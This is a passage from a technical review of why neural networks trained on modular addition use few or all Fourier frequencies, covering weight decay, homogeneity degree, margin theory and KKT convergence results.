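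McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each type at each of four widths, from 512 neurons to about 16,000, with modulus 59. Neurons in the narrower networks often had a weak second frequency, and this became rarer as the width increased. Counting with a low cutoff would therefore give more frequencies in a narrow network, even if the main ones were the same.

These choices can change a count from three to six or eight, but not to all 56, so they do not explain the difference between Nanda's transformer and the networks that use every frequency.

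### One-hot networks that use every frequency

Morwani and colleagues trained two one-hot networks at p = 71, where there are 35 frequencies. Both had 500 hidden neurons, more than the 280 that the theorem requires. One had squared activation and a penalty on the L2,3 norm, as in the theorem. The other had ReLU activation and a penalty on the ordinary L2 norm, so the theorem did not cover it. Both penalties had a coefficient of 10⁻⁴.

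Both runs used plain gradient descent for 40,000 steps, with an unusual learning rate schedule. The rate started at 0.05 and doubled every 1,000 steps until step 10,000, when it reached its final value of 51.2. The increase was meant to keep the weights moving late in training, when the gradient becomes exponentially small.

In both networks, the neurons ended up spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies. An exactly even split would give each frequency about 14 neurons, compared with eight in the theorem's construction.

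Morwani and colleagues measured the share of each neuron's Fourier power at its strongest frequency. Under the theorem, this share should be 1. It was almost exactly 1 in the squared network but around 0.9 in the ReLU network. The ReLU network therefore uses the number of frequencies given by the theorem, but its neurons match the theorem only approximately.

The normalized L2,3 margin of the squared network approached the theoretical maximum, which is about 0.00046 for p = 71. The margin alone would not show that every frequency is present, because by the formula for R(K), a network with 34 of the 35 frequencies at equal strength has 97% of the maximum margin. Its margin curve would be hard to tell apart from that of a network with all 35. The count of neurons at each frequency is stronger evidence.

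The ReLU network of He and colleagues that used all 11 frequencies at p = 23 had 512 neurons, about 47 per frequency. They trained it with AdamW at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which shows that a network can cover every frequency without the doubling schedule. They report that their findings hold for other values of p if the network is wide enough and training goes well. But p = 23 is an easy case because there are so few frequencies and so many neurons. If each neuron chose one of the 11 frequencies at random, the chance of missing even one frequency would be far below one in a billion.

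The same is nearly true for the networks at p = 71. If each of the 500 neurons were assigned one of the 35 frequencies at random, the expected number of missing frequencies would be 35 × (34/35)^500, or about 0.00002. We would therefore expect full coverage if the neurons settled on frequencies independently, whether or not training favored a large margin. The networks' approach to the maximum L2,3 margin is more specific evidence for the theorem, because it also requires the right phases and a balance between the frequencies.

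### Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer

The transformers in the experiments so far have attention, learned embeddings and strong weight decay, and most were trained on only part of the addition table. The one-hot networks have neither attention nor learned embeddings, and they were also trained differently. With so many differences at once, we cannot tell which one reduces the number of frequencies.

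McCracken and colleagues ran the experiment that separates these factors. They started with a one-hot ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and trained it for each modulus n from 59 to 66. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.00075 and an L2 penalty of 10⁻⁵, on 90% of the table. This network learned about n/2 frequencies, which is all of them. They then made one change at a time and kept the other settings the same:

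- a learned embedding of length 128 in front of the hidden layer;
- a second, third or fourth hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, with the inputs still one-hot.

Either change reduced the number of frequencies from about n/2 to a few. None of these networks has attention, so attention is not necessary for the reduction. The optimizer, penalty and training fraction were the same for all of them, so differences in those settings cannot explain it.

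| Network | Modulus | Hidden neurons | Optimizer and regularizer | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues: one-layer transformer | 113 | 512 | AdamW, weight decay 1 | 3 to 5 of 56 |
| Zhong and colleagues: Model A, constant attention | 59 | 512 | AdamW, weight decay 2 | 3 of 29 (6 in the embedding) |
| McCracken and colleagues: learned embedding, one hidden layer | 59 to 66 | 1,024 | Adam, L2 penalty 10⁻⁵ | a few of 29 to 33 |
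| McCracken and colleagues: one-hot, two to four hidden layers | 59 to 66 | 1,024 per layer | Adam, L2 penalty 10⁻⁵ | a few of 29 to 33 |
| McCracken and colleagues: one-hot, one hidden layer | 59 to 66 | 1,024 | Adam, L2 penalty 10⁻⁵ | about all of 29 to 33 |
| Morwani and colleagues: one-hot, squared | 71 | 500 | gradient descent, L2,3 penalty 10⁻⁴ | 35 of 35 |
| Morwani and colleagues: one-hot, ReLU | 71 | 500 | gradient descent, L2 penalty 10⁻⁴ | 35 of 35 |
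| He and colleagues: one-hot, ReLU | 23 | 512 | AdamW | 11 of 11 |

The gap between the theorem and practice therefore depends on architecture. In the table, one-hot networks with a single hidden layer use essentially every frequency under gradient descent, Adam and AdamW, and with both activations. Networks with an embedding or more hidden layers use a few, whether the regularization is strong or weak. The table covers only a few settings, so a one-hot network may not keep all its frequencies in every training run.

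The embedding has room for more frequencies than trained networks use, so a lack of dimensions does not explain why they don't use more. A frequency needs two dimensions, one for its cosine and one for its sine. All 56 frequencies at p = 113 would take 112 dimensions, and the embedding vectors of Nanda's transformer have 128. In the experiment with moduli up to 66, all the frequencies would take at most 65 dimensions, about half of the embedding.

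A one-hot network with two hidden layers also ends up with only a few frequencies, even though each neuron in the first layer has its own u and v and could learn any frequency. Shared embedding vectors therefore can't be the whole explanation. With both changes, later neurons receive their input through a shared layer of trained weights, which is the embedding in one case and the first hidden layer in the other.

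Widening the network does not add the missing frequencies either. For modulus 91, McCracken and colleagues increased the hidden layer of a network with a learned embedding from 128 neurons to about 8,000, and the average number of frequencies tended to fall. They say they do not fully understand why.

More depth also reduced the number of frequencies at almost all the learning rates and penalties tested. Yet the deeper networks had lower loss and larger margins than the shallower ones, so fewer frequencies do not imply a smaller margin when the architecture also changes.

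### Growth with the modulus

In networks that use only a few frequencies, the number of frequencies grows slowly with the modulus n. McCracken and colleagues measured it in networks without attention for moduli from 3 to 4,999, and in transformers with constant or ordinary attention for moduli from 7 to 4,013. Curves of the form α + β log n fit the average number of frequencies very well for all three types of network. For n = 4,999, there are 2,499 available frequencies, while the natural logarithm of n is only 8.5.

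The training settings changed as the modulus increased. In the networks without attention, the learning rate fell from 0.01 at n = 3 to 0.0001 at n = 4,999, and the L2 penalty fell from 0.005 to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The number of hidden neurons was always eight times the modulus. The logarithmic growth was therefore observed across networks with settings chosen for each size, and fixed settings might give a different curve.

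The growth agrees with McCracken and colleagues' theorem about random frequencies. In networks with moduli 89 and 91, they found about ln n frequencies, or 4.5. The theorem's threshold is the same for one choice of its constants, but this match is weak evidence because other constants would give other numbers.

A much larger experiment gives a similar average. McCracken and colleagues trained networks from 100,000 random seeds with modulus 91 and found each of the 45 frequencies about 10,000 times, an average of about 4.5 frequencies per network. The counts were also nearly equal across frequencies for the prime modulus 89. No frequency is generally better than another, and which ones a network keeps depends on the random seed.

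However, the frequencies within one network are not independent. A network with frequency 2 is less likely to also have frequency 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues suggest that frequencies related by doubling raise the scores of the same wrong answers, which would increase the loss. Trained networks may therefore do somewhat better than networks with the same number of frequencies drawn at random. Networks with a single frequency are rare, and McCracken and colleagues found them only at the edge of the range of settings they searched.

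McCracken and colleagues leave open why adding an embedding or a second layer reduces the number of frequencies so sharply, and ask whether the training dynamics are very different in the two cases. Both changes add at least one layer of trained weights, which raises the homogeneity degree of a network without biases. The same weight penalty may then favor a different division of strength among frequencies.

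## Whether weight decay penalizes the norm in the theorem

Weight decay penalizes the squared L2 norm whatever the network's homogeneity degree, while the theorem uses a norm chosen to suit that degree. The two norms agree only at degree 2. If we ignore biases, the one-hot ReLU network of McCracken and colleagues has degree 2. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer, the two changes that removed most of its frequencies, raises the degree to 3.

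### The cost of a stronger component

Call any part of a network that has its own weights a component. The neurons that carry one frequency are an example. Let x be the component's strength, meaning the size of its contribution to the logits. If we multiply the component's weights by λ, its strength grows by a factor of λ^ν and its squared L2 norm by λ². Raising the strength from 1 to x therefore takes λ = x^(1/ν), and the squared norm grows by a factor of

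λ² = x^(2/ν).

At degree 2, the penalty is proportional to the strength, so two components of strength 1 have the same total penalty as one of strength 2. At degree 3, the penalty for a component of strength 2 is only 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, times the penalty for one of strength 1, so strengthening an existing component increases the total penalty less than adding another one.

The last two columns below give the factor by which the squared norm grows when we split a fixed total strength equally among several components instead of giving it all to one.

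| Degree ν | Cost of strength x | 5 components | 56 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | x^(2/3) | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 | x^(2/5) | 2.6 | 11.2 |

At degree 3, the L2,3 norm does not favor a few strong components, because its cube is a sum over neurons and scales by λ³, as the logits do. For a network of degree ν, Morwani and colleagues use the L2,ν norm, so the penalty is again linear in the logits. This is the ordinary L2 norm at ν = 2, but at higher degrees weight decay favors a few strong components and the theorem's norm does not.

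We can also keep the degree fixed and change the norm. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) did this for ReLU-type networks of degree 2 in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They trained with variants of gradient descent that favor norms with other exponents α, and proved that the penalty on a neuron of strength x is then x^(α/2). Concentrating strength in a few neurons therefore gives a smaller penalty than spreading it out whenever the norm's exponent is smaller than the degree. In one experiment, they trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to reproduce the outputs of a network with three. With α = 1, the weights concentrated on a few neurons, and with α = 3, many more neurons stayed active.

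### Where the same exponent appears

*Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) proves a version of the rule for networks that sum the outputs of separate ReLU subnetworks. If each subnetwork has L layers, training with weight decay is equivalent to a problem that limits the sum of |a_j|^(2/L), where a_j is the coefficient of subnetwork j. The subnetworks share no weights, so each is a component in the sense above. The proof covers regression with squared error, not classification.

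*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) contains a result about frequencies. The network it studies sorts lists of D numbers into two classes. Each of the first L−1 layers applies a filter of length D to the list, treating the list as a closed loop, and the last layer takes a weighted sum. There is no activation function, so the network's output is just a weighted sum of the input numbers, with weights β.

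In the Fourier domain, applying such a filter multiplies each wave by a number. Wave j of β is therefore a product of L factors, one from each layer:

β̂(j) = ŵ₁(j) ŵ₂(j) ... ŵ_L(j).

For a given β̂(j), the squares of these factors have the smallest sum when all the factors have size |β̂(j)|^(1/L). The smallest squared L2 norm that produces β is then

L · Σ_j |β̂(j)|^(2/L).

This is the x^(2/ν) rule with ν = L, because every layer contributes one factor to the strength of the wave.

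Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent favors a small value of this sum even without weight decay. With two layers, it converges in direction to the network with the smallest sum of |β̂(j)| among those with margin at least 1. With more layers, the proof guarantees only a first-order stationary point of the problem with exponent 2/L, which may not be the best solution. The theorem assumes that the loss is exponential and goes to zero, that the weights and gradients converge in direction, and that the phases of the waves converge.

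Depth alone does not make linear networks sparse in frequency. Gunasekar and colleagues also showed that a fully connected linear network with one output converges to the L2 maximum-margin classifier at any depth. The convolutional network differs because each frequency has its own factor in every layer. Modular addition networks are fully connected, and their design does not separate the frequencies. But training gives each neuron one main frequency, so the frequencies end up with largely separate weights.

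A linear penalty can also lead to sparse solutions in the two-layer case. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) compares weight decay in ReLU networks to LASSO, a regression method that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets many coefficients to zero. A linear penalty is the same whether a fixed total strength is divided among few components or many, so the number used depends on which fits the data better. In modular addition, the margin is largest when the strength is spread equally over all the frequencies, so we expect all of them to remain at degree 2.

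Ordinary training may also miss a sparse optimum. *PathProx* (2022) notes that gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces the sparse networks that the equivalent penalty favors, and proposes a different algorithm to find them.

### Competing circuits in modular addition

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, applied the rule to a different choice in modular addition, between a circuit that memorizes the training examples and one that generalizes. A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, and a more efficient circuit needs a smaller weight norm to produce logits of a given size. In their explanation of grokking, the network learns the memorizing circuit first, and weight decay later shifts strength to the more efficient generalizing circuit.

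They model the weight decay penalty on a circuit of strength w as w^(2/κ) P², where P is the circuit's norm at strength 1 and κ plays the role of ν. They prove in Theorem D.4 that for κ < 2 every circuit keeps some strength, with more efficient circuits keeping more. For κ ≥ 2, any circuit less efficient than the best one gets none. When κ > 2, what they call a "rich get richer" effect gives all the strength to a single circuit.

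The theorem assumes that all the circuits produce identical logits on the training examples. Different frequencies produce different logits, so we cannot treat each frequency as a circuit and conclude from the theorem that the network will use only one. The number of frequencies depends on whether the larger margin from combining them outweighs the extra norm.

Even in the case of memorization and generalization, a network may end up using both. Varma and colleagues trained networks on datasets of roughly the size at which the memorizing and generalizing circuits should be equally efficient. In one run, test accuracy rose late in training but stopped at 83%, which they explain as a mixture of the two circuits.

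### Five frequencies against fifty-six

We now compare the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' transformer with the full set at p = 113. This comparison is a calculation, not a published result. It uses the one-hot squared network of degree 3, the full table and the eight-neuron construction, and gives all neurons equal norms.

Under the theorem's norm, the comparison is the relative margin R(K). The closest wrong answer for the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 is 16 residues away from the correct one. At that distance, the five cosines are 0.994, 0.962, 0.341, 0.945 and −0.651. They add up to about 2.59, compared with 5 at the correct answer, so

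R = (112/113) · (5 − 2.59)/5 ≈ 0.48.

If both networks are instead rescaled to L2 norm 1, each neuron in a network of N equal neurons has norm N^(−1/2) and contributes in proportion to the cube of its norm. The network's total strength is therefore proportional to N · N^(−3/2) = N^(−1/2). The full network has 448 neurons and the five-frequency network has 40, so the smaller network's total strength is larger by a factor of √(448/40) = √(56/5), or about 3.35. Multiplying this by 0.48 shows that the five-frequency network has about 1.6 times the margin of the full one under the L2 norm.

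The same calculation for the other seeds gives the following margins relative to the full network. The lookup table is the network with two neurons for each pair (a, b).

| Network at p = 113 | Neurons | Margin under L2,3 | Margin under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 frequencies | 448 | 1 | 1 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 40 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| 31, 45, 49, 52 | 32 | 0.38 | 1.4 |
| 2, 9, 19, 31 | 32 | 0.34 | 1.3 |
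| 17, 32, 42, 51 | 32 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| 40, 44, 53 | 24 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| Any one frequency | 8 | 0.0015 | 0.011 |
| Lookup table | 25,538 | 0.13 | 0.017 |

Four of the five sets found in trained transformers beat the full set under the L2 norm. The set of three frequencies does not, and a single frequency is still far too few.

The full set still does best when p is small. At p = 7, the frequencies {1, 2} have R = 0.69 and gain a factor of only √(3/2), for a total of 0.84. Putting about 64% of the strength on frequency 2 raises this to 0.98, still just below the full set.

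### How many frequencies the L2 norm favors

The comparison also puts an upper limit on the best number of frequencies at p = 113. A network with m frequencies of equal strength has R ≤ 1, so its L2 margin is at most √(56/m) times that of the full network. This factor is less than 1.6 when m ≥ 22, so with eight neurons per frequency, every equal-strength network with 22 or more frequencies has a smaller L2 margin than the five-frequency one.

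We can extend this argument to larger p with McCracken and colleagues' heuristic estimate that a number of random frequencies proportional to ln p is enough for a relative margin of, say, 0.3. Adding frequencies can raise R to at most 1, while the total strength keeps falling as 1/√m, so the best number of frequencies grows no faster than a multiple of ln p. McCracken and colleagues measured logarithmic growth, which we would expect if training favored a large L2 margin at degree 3, although their networks did not have squared activations.

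However, a network that already uses all 56 frequencies equally cannot improve its L2 margin by small steps. Dropping any one frequency leaves R at 0.98 and gains a factor of only 1.009, so the L2 margin falls by about 1%. Moving a little strength from some frequencies to others also lowers the L2 margin. It breaks the tie between the wrong answers, which reduces the margin in proportion to the amount moved, while the norm falls only in proportion to the square of that amount.

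Larger changes can raise the L2 margin. Removing frequencies 1, 2 and 3 together raises it by about 0.3%. Training could therefore stay close to the full set of frequencies even though networks with fewer frequencies have a larger margin.

These calculations show that the uniform all-frequency network is not the L2 optimum at p = 113, but they do not identify the optimum. An optimal network might use unequal strengths, or fewer neurons per frequency, which would leave some unwanted terms in its logits. It might also contain every frequency, with most of them very weak.

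The advantage of the five frequencies also depends on the number of neurons. If we spread the same five frequencies evenly over 448 neurons, the total strength matches the full network's and the relative margin drops back to 0.48. In a one-hot squared network, weight decay favors fewer active neurons, and it favors fewer frequencies only because each frequency needs several neurons.

### Shared embeddings

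The rule can still apply to networks with a learned embedding, even though their components do not have separate weights because all the neurons use the same embedding vectors. Each frequency takes up a plane in the embedding space. If the planes are perpendicular and each neuron uses only one of them, we can rotate the embedding space so that each frequency has its own coordinates. Rotations leave the L2 norm unchanged, so the total L2 penalty is the sum of the penalties for each frequency.

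In a ReLU network of this kind, let A be the squared norm of one frequency's embedding plane, B that of its neurons' input weights and C that of their output weights. If the frequency's neurons all have the same norm, its strength is proportional to √(ABC), however many neurons it has. For a given strength x, the total A + B + C is smallest when A, B and C are equal, and it is then proportional to x^(2/3).

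Without the embedding, only two sets of weights remain, and the strength is proportional to √(BC). The smallest total B + C that gives strength x is therefore proportional to x. In a one-hot ReLU network, spreading a given strength over more neurons or more frequencies doesn't increase the smallest total. With an embedding, more neurons still don't increase it, but more frequencies do.

A second hidden layer has the same effect as an embedding, as long as each neuron in that layer also uses only one frequency. Each frequency again has three sets of weights, and its weight decay penalty is again proportional to x^(2/3). If neurons combine several frequencies, the penalty no longer splits into a separate term for each frequency, and the calculation is only approximate.

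An embedding followed by the hidden layer's input weights is a pair of linear layers. Gunasekar and colleagues explain that a fully connected linear network with two layers and several outputs favors a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. These values measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. A small nuclear norm favors matrices that act in few directions, and here each frequency takes up two. They suspect that more layers would strengthen this preference, but leave the exact form to future work.

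### Comparison with the measured counts

The rule predicts the main difference in the frequency counts. One-hot ReLU networks with one hidden layer, such as that of He and colleagues, have a linear penalty and kept all or nearly all of their frequencies, while McCracken and colleagues' higher-degree networks kept only a few. More layers favor concentration more strongly, which agrees with the even lower counts in deeper networks.

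The rule also explains why widening the hidden layer does not restore the missing frequencies. In a ReLU network with an embedding, the penalty for a frequency does not depend on how many neurons carry it. The rule does not explain why the average number of frequencies tended to fall as the width increased.

The two one-hot networks of Morwani and colleagues cannot show whether a mismatch between the norm and the degree removes frequencies, because the norm matched the degree in both. The squared network had an L2,3 penalty and the ReLU network an L2 penalty, so in each network the penalty grew linearly with the size of a neuron's contribution to the output. A more direct test would be to train the squared network at a large p with ordinary weight decay and count its frequencies.

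Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, come close to this test. They trained one-hot networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that behaves partly like a squared activation when its input is small. For small weights, they derived how the strength of a wave in each set of a neuron's weights changes. For the weights u, ignoring phases, the equation is approximately

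change in |û| = C|v̂||ŵ| − λ|û|,

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. The equations for v and w have the same form.

The growth term is a product of two strengths, so it is tiny when all three are small, and weight decay then shrinks the neuron further. Once the strengths are large enough, growth overtakes decay. In the experiments, most neurons shrank toward zero while a few grew, and the growing ones had one dominant frequency. This agrees with the preference for few neurons at degree 3. But a few surviving neurons can cover many frequencies between them, so the result does not determine how many frequencies remain.

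*Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) provides evidence that the choice of penalty affects the frequencies a network uses. Its networks had 512 hidden neurons and 48 available frequencies. Strong weight decay concentrated the neurons on a few frequencies, while a different norm penalty produced clusters of about ten neurons for each frequency. Weight decay mostly kept low frequencies. The x^(2/ν) rule cannot explain this because it penalizes every frequency equally.

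### Results that do not fit

Nanda and colleagues' transformers kept more frequencies with dropout than with weight decay, as we would expect if weight decay removes frequencies. But even with dropout they used only a small fraction of the available frequencies, so explicit weight decay cannot be the only reason they use so few.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) raises a related objection to the account of Varma and colleagues. Its networks learned modular arithmetic without weight decay, and their L2 norm kept increasing while they generalized. The paper concludes that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking.

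Still, a growing norm does not rule out a preference for efficient components. Without weight decay, cross-entropy makes the weights grow whichever components the network uses. In Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem, the norm grows without limit and gradient descent still favors sparse frequencies. The relevant quantity is the margin relative to the norm, and the norm alone is not enough to tell whether this ratio is rising or falling.

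McCracken and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, which may favor a different norm even when the explicit penalty is on the squared L2 norm. This makes the exponent 2/ν less certain for both the one-hot and embedding networks, but it does not undermine the comparison between them, because both used the same optimizer and penalty.

Transformers are harder still, because with ordinary attention they have no homogeneity degree. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, cause a similar problem. They combine paths through different numbers of weight matrices, so scaling all the weights by a constant multiplies the paths' outputs by different powers of that constant.

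Gunasekar and colleagues explain that in a homogeneous model, the smallest network with margin 1 and the smallest with margin 10 are the same up to scale. Without homogeneity, they can differ by more than scale, so the best number of frequencies may depend on how large the logits have become.

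## What convergence theorems guarantee for homogeneous networks

The L2 margins above determine which network is best, but not whether training finds it. Most theorems on this question guarantee only convergence to a KKT point. In modular addition, even a single-frequency network can be a KKT point.

### The minimum of the penalized loss

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, add an explicit penalty to the training loss and consider the weights that minimize

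average cross-entropy + λ‖θ‖^r,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and r is any positive number. They assume that the network is homogeneous and that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. They then prove that, as λ goes to zero, the normalized margin of the global minimizer approaches the largest possible value. This holds for any norm, depth and width.

A weak penalty allows large weights, and the loss is then roughly exp(−γ‖θ‖^ν), where γ is the normalized margin. Two networks with the same norm have the same penalty, but the one with the larger γ has a lower loss.

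Morwani and colleagues use this result to connect their theorem to training. With a weak L2,3 penalty, the global minimizer for the squared network comes close to a network that uses every frequency. With ordinary weight decay, its margin instead approaches the largest L2 margin, which the uniform all-frequency network does not have at p = 113. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent finds the minimizer from random initial weights.

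### Training without a penalty

Lyu and Li study the path that training takes. They assume that the network is homogeneous, that the loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does, and that the training loss at some point falls so low that the network must classify every example correctly. From then on, under gradient flow without weight decay:

- the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without limit;
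- a smoothed version of the normalized L2 margin never decreases;
- any direction that the weights approach again and again, ever more closely, is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem (the smallest L2 norm with a margin of at least 1).

The smoothed margin replaces the minimum over the N examples with a soft minimum. With an exponential loss, it differs from the true margin by at most (log N)/‖θ‖^ν, so the difference shrinks toward zero as the weights grow.

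For the squared network, these results also hold for ordinary gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, because its outputs are smooth functions of the weights. For ReLU networks, they hold only for gradient flow.

The weights might still move from one KKT direction to another forever. Lyu and Li describe a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction keeps circling. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, rule this out for networks built from standard layers by proving that the direction travels only a finite distance. Their proof covers binary classification, whereas modular addition has p classes, but they expect their tools to extend to cross-entropy. If the tools do extend, the relative strengths of the frequencies must approach fixed values.

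Real training stops after a finite time. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) describes the resulting network as an approximate KKT point, which satisfies the KKT conditions up to errors that shrink to zero as training time grows.

For linear models, every KKT point is a global optimum. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on these models converges to the maximum-margin direction, although very slowly.

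### A KKT point with twice the squared norm it needs

One of the examples of Vardi and colleagues has only four weights. The network multiplies each of two inputs by a product of two weights and adds the results:

f(x) = w₁v₁x₁ + w₂v₂x₂.

The only training example is x = (1, 2), with a positive label. Training starts from w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = 0. The gradients for w₂ and v₂ are proportional to v₂ and w₂ respectively, so both weights stay at zero. Gradient flow converges in direction to w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = 0, which is a KKT point with squared norm 2.

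The second input is twice as large, so it needs smaller weights to produce the same output. Setting w₂ = v₂ = 1/√2 and the other two weights to zero also gives an output of 1, with a squared norm of only 1. The KKT point is not a local optimum either, because for any small ε > 0, the weights w₁ = v₁ = √(1−ε) and w₂ = v₂ = √(ε/2) keep the output at 1 and reduce the squared norm to 2−ε.

This failure depends on weights that are exactly zero. Vardi and colleagues prove that if a two-layer linear network without shared weights converges to a KKT point where every hidden neuron has nonzero input weights, that point is a global optimum. For ReLU networks, they show that the same condition does not guarantee even a local optimum.

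ReLU networks can also fail to maximize the margin from an ordinary random start. Vardi and colleagues construct a dataset of two examples for a network with two ReLU neurons. With a fixed positive probability, one neuron starts active on both examples and the other on neither. The inactive neuron receives no gradient, so its weights never change, even though using it would reduce the norm.

That trap is very unlikely at the start of training in a one-hot network on the full addition table. A neuron is inactive on every pair only if the largest u_a and the largest v_b sum to less than zero, which requires every u_a or every v_b to be negative. If the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of this is at most 2^(−112) for p = 113. Neurons may still become inactive later in training.

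### Wide networks of degree 2

A stronger guarantee exists for degree 2. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove that gradient flow reaches the global maximum margin under these conditions:

- the network has one hidden layer with infinitely many neurons, each of degree 2;
- the initial neurons point in every possible direction;
- the distribution of the neurons' directions converges, as do the relative weights that the loss gives to the training examples.

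The margin in Chizat and Bach's theorem is relative to the sum of the neurons' squared norms, which weight decay penalizes. They leave open whether the convergence in the third condition always happens, and note that the proof depends on a property specific to degree 2.

The one-hot ReLU network comes closest to these conditions, but the theorem requires two classes and neurons that are differentiable functions of their weights, which ReLU neurons are not. Chizat and Bach's experiments suggest that the result still describes two-layer ReLU networks well. The proof does not apply to the one-hot squared network or to a ReLU network with a learned embedding, because both have degree 3.

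Ji and Telgarsky give a version for finite width. Their neurons use a squared ReLU and have fixed output signs, so the network is also homogeneous of degree 2. If, at some point in training, every possible direction has neurons of each sign within distance ε, and every neuron is within ε of its final direction, then the final margin is within 4ε of the best possible. But the number of neurons needed to cover every direction grows exponentially with the number of weights per neuron, and a one-hot neuron at p = 113 has 339 weights.

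Wei and colleagues add noise so that they don't need a rich initialization. Their algorithm in effect re-initializes a tiny fraction of the neurons at every step, so every direction always has some small neurons. For infinitely wide two-layer networks of degree 2, they prove that the algorithm finds the global minimum of the penalized loss in polynomial time.

### Networks that are only nearly homogeneous

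Many networks are not exactly homogeneous because they have biases, skip connections or smooth activations such as GELU. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extend the results of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky to networks that are homogeneous of some degree M, apart from terms that grow more slowly with the size of the weights.

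They assume two classes, an exponential loss, and a training loss that at some point becomes small compared with the effect of these slower terms. From then on, the normalized margin increases almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges. Under an extra smoothness condition, the final direction is a KKT point for a network that keeps only the terms of degree M. For a network with skip connections, the KKT conditions therefore involve only the paths of the highest degree.

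The one-hot GELU networks of Wang and colleagues show that the degree can change during training. GELU is partly quadratic at small inputs, which gives degree 3, but it approaches ReLU at large inputs, so the degree in these theorems is 2. A network could lose frequencies early in training, while it still behaves like one of degree 3, and the theorems would not reflect this. The KKT result also requires the simplified network to have continuous derivatives. ReLU's derivative is not continuous, so only the margin and direction results apply to GELU networks.

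Cai and colleagues cover linear attention and ReLU attention, but not normalization layers or the usual softmax attention. So none of these theorems applies to the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

### A KKT point with one frequency

We derive below what a KKT guarantee means for modular addition, using the one-hot squared network, the full table and the L2 norm. This derivation is not a published result.

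For each pair (a, b) and each wrong answer c, the margin problem has a constraint requiring the correct answer's lead over c to be at least 1. At a KKT point, the network's weights equal the sum of the gradients of these leads, each scaled by its constraint's multiplier. A multiplier can be positive only if the corresponding lead is exactly 1.

Suppose that the multipliers depend only on d = c−a−b, and write them as μ_d, with the same value for d and −d. If we multiply every lead by its multiplier and add up the results, the terms with u_a² and v_b² cancel, as they did in the proof of the all-frequencies theorem. Each neuron then contributes

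(2/p) Σ_{j≠0} P(j) û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), where P(j) = Σ_{d≠0} μ_d (1 − cos(2πjd/p)).

This is the formula of Morwani and colleagues with a separate factor P(j), which we call the pull, for each frequency j. The pull is large if a wave of that frequency separates the correct answer well from the wrong answers that have large multipliers.

Now take a neuron with a single frequency k, the same amplitude A in u, v and w, and phases that satisfy φ_u + φ_v = φ_w. The gradient of its contribution consists of the same three waves with amplitude pP(k)A². A KKT point requires the gradient to equal the weights, so

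A = 1/(pP(k)).

A neuron whose weights are all zero also meets the requirement. Every term in its contribution is a product of three weights, so its gradient is zero.

To satisfy the constraints, we give six neurons the frequency k and phases that cancel the unwanted terms, and set all other neurons to zero. The logits are then 3A³ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). The closest wrong answers are at the two values of d for which kd is 1 or −1 mod p. We choose A so that the lead over these answers is exactly 1, and give all other wrong answers a multiplier of zero. Raising the two remaining multipliers together raises P(k) in proportion, so we can choose them to make A equal to 1/(pP(k)), which completes the KKT conditions.

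For p = 7 and k = 1, the amplitude is about 0.960, the two multipliers are about 0.198, and the network's norm is 7.62. The network with all three frequencies at equal strength is also a KKT point, with 18 neurons of amplitude 0.457, a multiplier of 0.045 for every wrong answer, and a norm of 6.28. At p = 113, the single-frequency and uniform all-frequency networks are both KKT points, although the single-frequency network has a far smaller L2 margin.

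The argument extends to any nonempty set of frequencies K. We give each frequency in K six neurons and choose the amplitudes that reach a margin of 1 with the smallest norm. The first-order conditions for this smaller problem supply multipliers μ_d and require A_k = 1/(pP(k)) for every frequency with nonzero strength. This is the same condition as before, so the solution is also a KKT point of the full problem. The KKT point uses only frequencies in K, but it may not use all of them, because some amplitudes may be zero at the minimum.

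Gradient flow can converge to such points. If training starts with phase-balanced groups of equal neurons whose frequencies are all in K, symmetry keeps the groups balanced and no other frequency appears. So no theorem that covers every initialization can guarantee more frequencies than K contains.

Weight decay does not remove the single-frequency solution. With cross-entropy, the negative gradient of the loss is a sum of the leads' gradients, each weighted by the predicted probability of the corresponding wrong answer. These probabilities therefore serve as the multipliers. In a single-frequency network they depend only on d, so if the decay is weak enough, the network is a stationary point of the penalized loss at some amplitude A.

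The derivation assumes that the training set contains every pair (a, b). If some pairs are missing, the sums over a and b no longer cancel exactly, and a network with pure waves is generally not a KKT point.

### Whether a missing frequency can grow

In this argument, the missing frequencies start at exactly zero. But random initial weights contain some of every frequency, so we need to know whether a small amount of a missing frequency grows.

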